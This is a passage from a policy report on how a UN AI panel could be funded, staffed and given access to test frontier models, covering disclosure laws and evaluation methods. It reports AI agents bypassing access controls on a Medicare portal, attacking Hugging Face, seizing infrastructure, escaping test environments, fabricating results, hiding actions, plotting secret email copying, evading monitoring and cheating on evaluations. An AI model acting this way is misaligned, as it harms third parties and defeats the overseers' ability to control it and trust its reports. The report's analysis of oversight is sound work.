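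This arrangement has been productive. Forty people with careers elsewhere wrote a broad assessment in three months, and a thematic brief followed in September. The drafters answered to the Panel on content, and to the university that employed them only on administrative matters. The method works because reading and writing can fit around another job, but a test of an unreleased model may need several people in a secure room for weeks, at a time the developer sets. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff for such work, and the UN has no comparable team.

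### Who pays, and who has an interest

The report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and says that without them the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The Assembly wanted the Panel to be independent of governments and industry but gave it no money of its own, so the Panel had to accept help from governments and from a philanthropy funded by a technology fortune.

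A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the Panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions or separating cash from in-kind support. The Panel had also not published individual members' declarations of interests. The critics added that none of this was evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she was not writing as an opponent of the idea.

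On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the harsher allegation that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

The public documents support part of the concern. They show that a private fund with roots in the technology industry helped pay for the Panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The documents do not show that the Omidyar Network Fund financed either AI company, and they do not link any donor or employer to a particular finding. To test the allegation properly, an outsider would need the members' declarations and the donors' agreements with the UN.

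The headline may overstate what the acknowledgement shows. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could affect someone's judgement, whether or not it does. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts because some were expected to have them. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but states made disclosure mandatory during the negotiations.

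The weakness is in what follows a disclosure. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel presents disclosure as a safeguard of impartiality but describes no procedure for acting on one. Members promise, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source, but the states left the rules on conflicts of interest to the Panel's own chairs. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that an assembly of all member states decides such rules at the two scientific panels that advise governments on climate and on biodiversity.

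Other bodies have stricter practices. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations, according to Tucker and colleagues. They want the AI Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee that can remove a member from a topic. They also want pooled funding, so that nobody can link a donor to a particular piece of work, and a firm separation between the scientists and ODET, which has its own policy aims.

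Some industry experts would decline to serve if their shareholdings were public. That loss seems tolerable for a panel that summarises published research, because readers can check its sources and plenty of academics applied.

Governments, like firms, can create conflicts of interest. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This concern would be greater on a testing team, because an inspector could also take secrets back to their government.

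### What 40 testers would cost

The estimate below covers the money the UN would need for its own team of 40 people testing 12 models a year. It excludes the cost of training models and of any visits to data centres.

The cost of running the tests is the hardest number to estimate. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, described a run of 68 mathematics problems with each attempt capped at $300 or 72 hours. One pass through the set therefore costs at most $20,400 per model (68 × $300). All of Epoch's attempts together cost over $220,000. This report's estimate assumes that each model goes through 20 sets of tests, at $20,400 per set.

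The staff figures include pensions, insurance and other benefits as well as salary. In the first version, each person costs $250,000 a year, about what a specialist on UN terms might cost. The second version doubles this for the 28 technical staff, which would still be less than many offers from developers. If donors paid, the UN would normally add a 13% charge for administration.

| Item | Assumption | At UN pay | With higher technical pay |
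|---|---|---|---|
| 28 technical staff | $250,000 or $500,000 each | $7.0m | $14.0m |
| 12 security, legal and administrative staff | $250,000 each | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Running the tests | 12 models × 20 sets × $20,400 | $4.9m | $4.9m |
| Secure premises and equipment | Lump sum | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Outside specialists and human comparison groups | Lump sum | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Travel | $15,000 per person | $0.6m | $0.6m |
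| UN administrative charge | 13% of the above | $2.7m | $3.6m |
| **Total per year** | | **$23.2m** | **$31.1m** |

Either total is less than 1% of the core budget proposed for 2027, and roughly a quarter to a third of the budget UK AISI had. It is also more than half of the $40.8 million that Guterres proposes to save next year, so paying for it from the regular budget would reverse much of a cut that states had just requested. A few interested governments could fund it together without much difficulty.

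The total depends much more on the cost of the tests than on salaries. Doubling technical pay adds about $8 million. If each set of tests cost $220,000, as much as all of Epoch's attempts combined, the runs alone would cost $52.8 million and the total at UN pay would be about $77 million. Tests could cost this much because testers often need many attempts to find out what a model can do, and not all tests are as cheap to mark as mathematics problems. A study of whether a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory, for example, needs a laboratory and paid volunteers. A developer might supply the computing free of charge, but the team's working budget would then depend on the firm it was testing.

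### Borrowing the experts

The UN may not need to employ 40 testers, because it could borrow them. National AI institutes could second staff for a year or two. Governments could nominate specialists to a roster that the UN would draw on as needed. The UN could also contract universities or evaluation organisations such as METR for particular jobs.

Borrowing staff avoids most of the obstacles in the UN's hiring system. A seconded engineer keeps a national salary and can start within weeks. A roster of on-call specialists costs little between tests. Specialists who spend most of the year at a laboratory also stay current, while a permanent tester without access to new models would fall behind. Even the IAEA, which has its own inspectors, also uses experts paid by governments.

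The UN has learned that borrowing staff from governments can compromise its independence. In 1991 the Security Council created a commission to look for Iraq's weapons, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. In early 1999 it emerged that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership, and the commission never recovered. That December the Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. If the US or China lent an AI tester to an international body, the other government would suspect the tester of spying, whether or not the suspicion was deserved.

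Developing countries also object that only rich states can afford to lend people. They pressed this objection in the 1990s, when unpaid officers from a few governments made up much of the peacekeeping department's staff, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice. It kept an exception for very specialised skills that the UN's own staff lack. Testing frontier models would probably qualify for now, but a ten-year arrangement would be hard to justify under that exception.

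Contractors can also have commercial conflicts of interest. An evaluation organisation that works for the UN may later need access from a developer, who could refuse it because of a harsh report. Staff on loan from a national institute may have signed confidentiality agreements, so they could teach the UN their methods but not tell it what they found in earlier models.

The UN could easily adopt some safeguards, such as barring testers from working on models from a current or recent employer, publishing who pays each tester, and mixing nationalities on every team. A stricter rule barring Americans from testing American models and Chinese nationals from testing Chinese ones would exclude many of the people who know those models best. Long bans on working for a developer afterwards would put off the young engineers the UN most needs.

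How much independence the UN should pay for depends on whether others can repeat the test. With an open-weight model, a borrowed team can publish its method, and a sceptical government can run the same test on the same weights. A biased result would be easy to expose, so contractors are good enough. When a developer shows a closed model to one team for three weeks, nobody else can repeat the test, and other states have to take that team's word for the result. A body with only a few permanent posts should use them for tests of this second kind.

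## Obtaining information from firms and their home states

Even a well-funded testing team depends on what others let it see. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts rely mostly on test data that developers choose to share, and the companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests. Some developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and no outsider checks it.

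### From the developer's logs to an international body

Suppose a new model at a US developer breaks into a simulated power grid during a test. At first the break-in is recorded only in a log file. An engineer has to read the log, see that the result matters and tell a manager. The developer may then repeat the test with different settings and choose which run to report. It can leave out results without being dishonest, because engineers run thousands of tests and many are faulty.

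The home state is usually next to learn the result. A law may require the developer to report it, or the developer may volunteer it. Officials can then pass a summary to allies, classify the result indefinitely, or keep it secret while they repair their own systems. They can also step in earlier and tell the developer not to show the model to foreigners. In China, developers of many generative AI services must complete a security assessment before offering them to the public, and regulators don't publish these assessments. Chinese law also forbids firms from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval.

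A friendly government may also get access, normally on condition that it keeps the details confidential. An international body gets information last. It may receive one sentence in a published summary, months after the test, and can't tell what the earlier holders removed. It can also add to the delay, since a body like the Panel needs broad agreement among its members before it publishes.

Some information can come out without the developer's consent. The victim of an attack by an AI agent can disclose the attack publicly, and an employee can report a danger to the authorities. Neither source is dependable, because victims may not notice an attack and employees risk their careers by reporting.

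### Published reports and voluntary access

The most accessible channel is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's test results and safeguards. Anyone can read it, including the Panel, but the developer decides what goes in. In July 2025 OpenAI announced in the card for ChatGPT Agent that it would treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence of the capability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A week earlier, Elon Musk's xAI had released its model Grok 4 without any safety information. Testers later found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents.

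Developers also let selected outsiders test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with UK AISI and the US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. When CAISI combined them with an agent-hijacking attack, it could take over the agent's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI got useful security work from the arrangement, which helps explain why firms agree to such testing.

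The terms of access often restrict what the public learns. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own agents. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

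Some secrecy is reasonable here because a full description of the flaw could help an attacker. But readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a line of code or a major finding. An international body could accept redactions more safely if it kept the right to disclose how many there were and what they concerned.

### Legal duties to disclose

Three laws now turn part of this voluntary reporting into a duty.

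The European Union's AI Act applies to any firm that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the firm is based. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer in the earlier example, whose 30,000 chips need 96 days to reach 10^26 operations, would pass 10^25 on about the tenth day. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by about day 24, long before training ended. The Commission can also demand technical documents, evaluate the model and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

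The EU is home to few frontier developers, but it gets this information because developers based elsewhere want to sell there. A large market can therefore partly make up for not being the home state, although a developer can still keep a model out of Europe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of material and their reason for removing it, as far as they safely can. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

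New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives firms only 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| Channel | Who receives the information | Can it go to an international body? |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Yes |
| Voluntary access | The chosen institute or evaluator | Only if the agreement allows it and the home state doesn't object |
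| EU AI Act | The European Commission, and in part national authorities | The Act provides for sharing confidential material with non-EU regulators, under confidentiality arrangements |
| California's SB 53 | The public, for frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services, for incidents | Public documents, yes; incident reports may go to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
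| New York's RAISE Act | The public, for safety frameworks; the new state office, for incidents | Public documents, yes; no dedicated channel for the rest |

The EU would probably have to amend its Act before the Commission could send confidential files to a UN inspectorate, because the inspectorate isn't the regulator of a non-EU country. California would have more trouble sharing files. The US Constitution limits the agreements that a state can make with foreign powers, so in practice the federal government would decide. From 2027 the Californian office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, which an international body could use immediately.

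At the federal level, President Trump's new AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Washington may learn of incidents earlier as a result, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to tell other countries.

### Models that never leave the firm

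Models that a firm uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to monitor. No customers can notice odd behaviour, and outside researchers can't query the models. Developers usually write system cards for a release, so an internal model may never have one. Yet an internal model can cause harm outside the firm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a "highly capable, internal-only research model" was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

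Most legal duties also begin with release. The EU AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act, also excludes a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. California goes further by requiring large developers to send its emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

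If a developer finds a model too dangerous to sell and keeps it in-house, outsiders learn less about it than about a safer model that it sells. Keeping the model in-house reduces the risk that criminals will misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risk that the model escapes its controls, because inside the firm it may have access to the developer's own code and computers.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared extensive unpublished information for a report published in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from test environments, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. No law currently brings this much information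 to the public, but it came only from firms that volunteered, and no Chinese developer was among them.

An international body could begin with a small request, such as a short notice that a firm is using an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The notice would reveal little that a competitor could copy, and the body would know which model to ask about.

### When Washington held models back from Britain

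Britain's AI Security Institute had the kind of early access to models that a UN testing body would want, but it depended on the developers' goodwill. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report the next day.

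A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", so the practice may predate the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute but made it available to some US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

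The security argument has some merit. If a model can find weaknesses in government networks, the home state will want to repair its own networks before more people can use the model. A short delay would also do little harm if nobody else had the model in the meantime. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while the British waited to test it.

A request from the White House appears to have been enough. The developers had reason to take it seriously, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Their agreements with UK AISI were voluntary, so they broke no legal duty by holding back.

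The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

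The reversal let developers share their models but didn't oblige them to. Britain's close alliance with the United States, its respected AI institute and its king helped it recover access within weeks. A UN body would have none of these advantages, and some of its members would be countries that Washington regards as rivals. It could try to get information from UK AISI instead, but the institute would be unlikely to risk its restored access by passing on what a developer or the White House wanted to keep private.

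### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal while looking for healthcare spending figures for an internal evaluation. The agent worked around access controls on the portal, which covers the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI says the agent reached only aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

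OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity that it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, after speaking to OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

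The Australian government therefore learned of the intrusion between 72 and 101 days after it happened, depending on which day in June it occurred. OpenAI didn't know about it for most of that time, but once it did, it took at least 10 days, and possibly as many as 40, to tell the government. The Australian authorities then took five days to involve the country's cyber security centre and eight more to tell the public. Emails and texts later revealed delays and worries within the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

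OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later, although it may have needed some of August to work out what its agent had done, and a false alarm would have wasted people's time. Many organisations keep server logs for only a few months, so investigators can lose evidence when a warning is slow. Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", particularly about the time OpenAI took to notify the authorities. Investigators were still checking whether the agent had touched three other Australian systems.

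The disclosure laws would probably not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that opened files of health statistics seems to fall outside this definition. Even if the law had applied, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to warn the Australian government.

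OpenAI has since become more forthcoming. In September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a new system for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November it reported that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI seems to be doing more than the law requires by reporting a near miss within weeks, but it still decides which near misses to report.

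### What the Panel could learn about the Hugging Face attack

The Panel published its brief on AI agents on 21 September, two days before Albanese spoke. OpenAI and the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach by then, but no public account existed for the Panel to use.

For the Hugging Face attack, the Panel could draw on OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's account is valuable because the company had its own evidence as the victim. Agents compromised its systems between 11 and 13 July, and it announced the attack on 16 July. It had also gone to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). By Hindustan Times' chronology, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

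Hugging Face couldn't see what had happened inside OpenAI. The Panel's sources on that were OpenAI's own account and the work of three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had let into its offices. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the researchers could read the agents' logs only on the premises, and their investigation covered one week of the roughly two-month episode. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

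Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" during the visits, and that the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If the investigation had ended after the original two days, the Panel might have repeated a mistaken account in good faith.

OpenAI's technical report covers the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's report covers its one week. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought the outsiders had arguably missed the most important part, in which agents took over much of OpenAI's infrastructure. The Panel had little independent evidence for checking OpenAI's account of that part.

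The researchers also could not read all the material OpenAI gave them, more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they used AI models to analyse it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were examining. Some of the Panel's evidence on why the agents acted as they did therefore depended on an AI system's interpretation of text that another had produced.

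Tucker and colleagues object to treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of motive. They argue that it shows only what text was plausible given an agent's training and the situation. The brief says, for example, that for the benefit of the group, agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. The Panel had anticipated this objection and explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way. The objection is much weaker against the account of the attack, because records of network connections and altered files don't depend on what an agent wrote about its reasons.

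OpenAI deserves some credit for giving critics access and supporting the publication of their report, since it had no obvious legal duty to do either. But METR notes in its report that such work depends on good relations with companies, and an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also guard their intellectual property.

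Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts from frontier developers to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX. The Panel can't compel them, but it could send developers written questions before each brief and publish any that go unanswered. Its July report already lists gaps in the evidence, so naming the firms that could fill them would be a small addition.

### What an overseer can infer from silence

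Publishing unanswered questions works only if readers treat silence as a bad sign. Economists have studied when readers should do so. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue that a seller who can prove a product's quality will end up revealing it, even if the quality is poor.

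Suppose five developers' models have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing, but can't lie. If all five say nothing, outsiders assume each model has the average score, which is 3. The developers with 4 and 5 then gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 also publishes. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, so outsiders can infer its score.

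This argument appeals to an overseer because it requires no law to compel disclosure, but it assumes outsiders know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that when outsiders lack this knowledge, those with bad results can stay silent without being identified. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having run the test, and one without a result can't prove that it has none. Outsiders would estimate a silent developer's score at about 2.6, because many silent developers are untested, and untested developers average 3. A developer that knows its score is 1 or 2 therefore does better by staying silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test.

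AI developers are much closer to Dye's case, because outsiders rarely know which tests a firm has run, particularly on internal models. Until August, OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare portal only because it hadn't looked. A request from its home state is another innocent reason for a firm to withhold something. When UK AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1, it couldn't tell from that alone whether Anthropic had something to hide or was following a request from the US government.

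Dye's argument also suggests that a simple remedy would be to require each developer to declare which tests it has run, even if the results stay confidential. Withholding a result would then count against the firm. The rule would need to include a minimum list of required tests, since a developer could otherwise avoid bad results by not testing.

Both theories assume that firms don't lie. An overseer also has to worry that a dangerous model may get a clean report. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 new models (20%) are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones, or 160 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. The other 800 models get a clean result, and 40 of them are dangerous. If an independent tester ran the test and reported everything, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 5%.

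Now suppose developers run the test themselves and replace half the flagged results with clean reports. This moves 80 dangerous and 20 safe models into the clean group, which now has 900 models, 120 of them dangerous. A model with a clean report therefore has a 13% chance of being dangerous.

| Share of flagged results replaced | Dangerous models with a clean report | Chance of danger after a clean report |
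|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| A quarter | 80 of 850 | 9% |
| Half | 120 of 900 | 13% |
| All | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

In the last row the report is worthless, because the chance of danger is the same as before the test. A developer can move down the table without falsifying any results. If it runs the test twice and publishes a clean result whenever it gets one, the chance of danger after a clean report is about 8%, assuming the two runs are independent.

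An overseer of 1,000 models would soon notice if developers reported 100 flagged results when it expected 200. But an international body might see only a dozen frontier models a year. Honest developers would then report two or three flagged results a year on average, and in more than a quarter of years they would report one or none by chance. The body could need many years of reports before the numbers alone justified an accusation of underreporting.

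An international body would learn more if developers listed each test in a register before running it. Medical journals have long required something similar for drug trials, because researchers tended to publish only the successful ones. A developer that registered two tests and published the results of one would have to explain what happened to the other. Someone would still have to check developers' computer records occasionally for unregistered tests.

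## Testing a model independently

A register would make it harder for developers to hide bad results, but they would still choose the tests and run them. In an independent evaluation, an outsider does both, but depends on the developer for access to the model and often for permission to publish.

### From scope to publication

An international body that wants to know whether a new model could break into a power grid's control network first has to agree with the developer on what to test. A model that fails alone may succeed with software that lets it run commands and keep notes, or with a skilled person correcting its mistakes. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testing moves from a single model to a system of several agents. A body without its own laboratory would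 lack the experience to choose between these set-ups and would probably accept the developer's suggestion.

The testers then need access to the model, usually through the developer's API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. An ordinary customer account isn't enough, because safeguards meant for the public also hide what the model can do. If the model refuses to attack the simulated grid, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is only following its safety training. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

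Outside testers often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that broke. A body without a laboratory could use an API from any office, but a developer would hesitate to give it an unprotected model unless it had secure premises and a record of keeping secrets.

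Such a body would probably struggle most with building the tasks. Nobody can test an attack on a real grid, so specialists have to build a cyber range, a simulated network with realistic weaknesses. UK AISI has one called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. The institute also uses 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testers must constantly replace these tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models can memorise published answers during training and now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. A UN body could borrow tasks from a national institute, but it would have to keep them secret and might not know their flaws.

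The range also has to stop the model from acting outside it. In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old range with a new one. In 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. If this can happen at one of the most experienced testing institutes, it could happen to a new UN team. National courts generally can't hear cases against the UN, so states would have to agree in advance on who compensates any victims.

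Once the range works, the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They rewrite instructions, add tools and allow more time. An inexperienced team may stop too early and wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Testers can partly check for this by asking the developer whether its internal results contradict their findings. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that its results did not. Such a statement would be of little use to a body with no results of its own to compare.

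Someone then has to score the attempts, which can require reading long records of what an agent did, and the testers have to run the test repeatedly. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, a tester who makes only three attempts has about a 51% chance of seeing no success (0.8³). With ten attempts, the chance is still about 11%. A body without the computing power or a lasting right to use the model could easily report, wrongly, that the model can't carry out the attack.

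Testers decide what to publish, though the developer may limit their choice. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If an international body had no test results of its own, such restrictions might cover almost everything it knew.

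### What each kind of access allows a tester to conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument that most later work on access builds on. At the time, outside testers of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs. Testers with this access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by observing it, but they can't prove that the ability is absent, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

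With white-box access, testers can calculate how small changes to a model's input would affect its output and use this to search for failures, which is much faster than guessing. They can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. To show that it doesn't, black-box testers can only collect conversations without such flattery, while white-box testers can check whether the activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If testers detect no difference, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The paper concedes that these methods are imperfect, and researchers can't yet interpret a whole frontier model.

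Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning therefore shows what a thief or a hostile customer could get out of the model. The developer can run the extra training on its own servers, so the testers don't need to hold the weights. But if a model breaks into the simulated grid only after training on thousands of examples of intrusions, the testers may have taught it the skill rather than revealed an ability it already had.

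Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to things such as training data, code and the developer's internal test results.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model can do what they saw it do | Whether it can do more |
| Fine-tuning | What someone could get from a modified model | Whether the training revealed an ability or taught it |
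| White-box | Whether there are signs of hidden abilities, and what causes a failure | How far current methods can be trusted on a very large model |
| Outside-the-box | Whether the developer's tests and safeguards match its claims | Whether the developer has handed over everything relevant |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a reasonable case that black-box tests, which need the least access, should be the required minimum because they examine the system itself, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is doubtful for frontier models, since the Panel reports that models may recognise when they are being tested and perform differently. More powerful methods could help, such as a classifier that uses a model's activations to judge whether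 it is being honest, but the Panel notes that independent testers could use this classifier on closed models only if developers gave them deeper access.

Developers have some reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues explain that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design. The developer could run the testers' white-box tools on its own servers without releasing the weights, or let the testers work in a secure room at its premises. Either arrangement would ease the fear that a foreign inspector might copy a model, but it would also let the developer watch what the testers were looking for.

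By January 2026 access had improved only a little. Charnock and colleagues found that some testers could now read the chain of thought and had more time, but many still had days instead of weeks and couldn't verify what developers told them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly described access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. The larger changes came in the autumn, after the summer's incidents, and have so far benefited a handful of organisations.

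### One model, two verdicts

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows what early access can reveal. The institute ran a pre-release version in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate filters that block hacking requests, switched off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software to reach those who rely on it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed such an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

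A customer couldn't easily have run this test, because the public version's filters might have stopped the attack. The 29.2% figure shows that Astra would attack fairly often in that simulation if the filters failed, not how often it attacks someone in ordinary use.

A different simulation produced the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol. Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to misbehave in the British test but about half as likely in this one. Both results may be correct, since the simulations gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A government that saw only one result could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

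### When access isn't enough

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from one set of attempts. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

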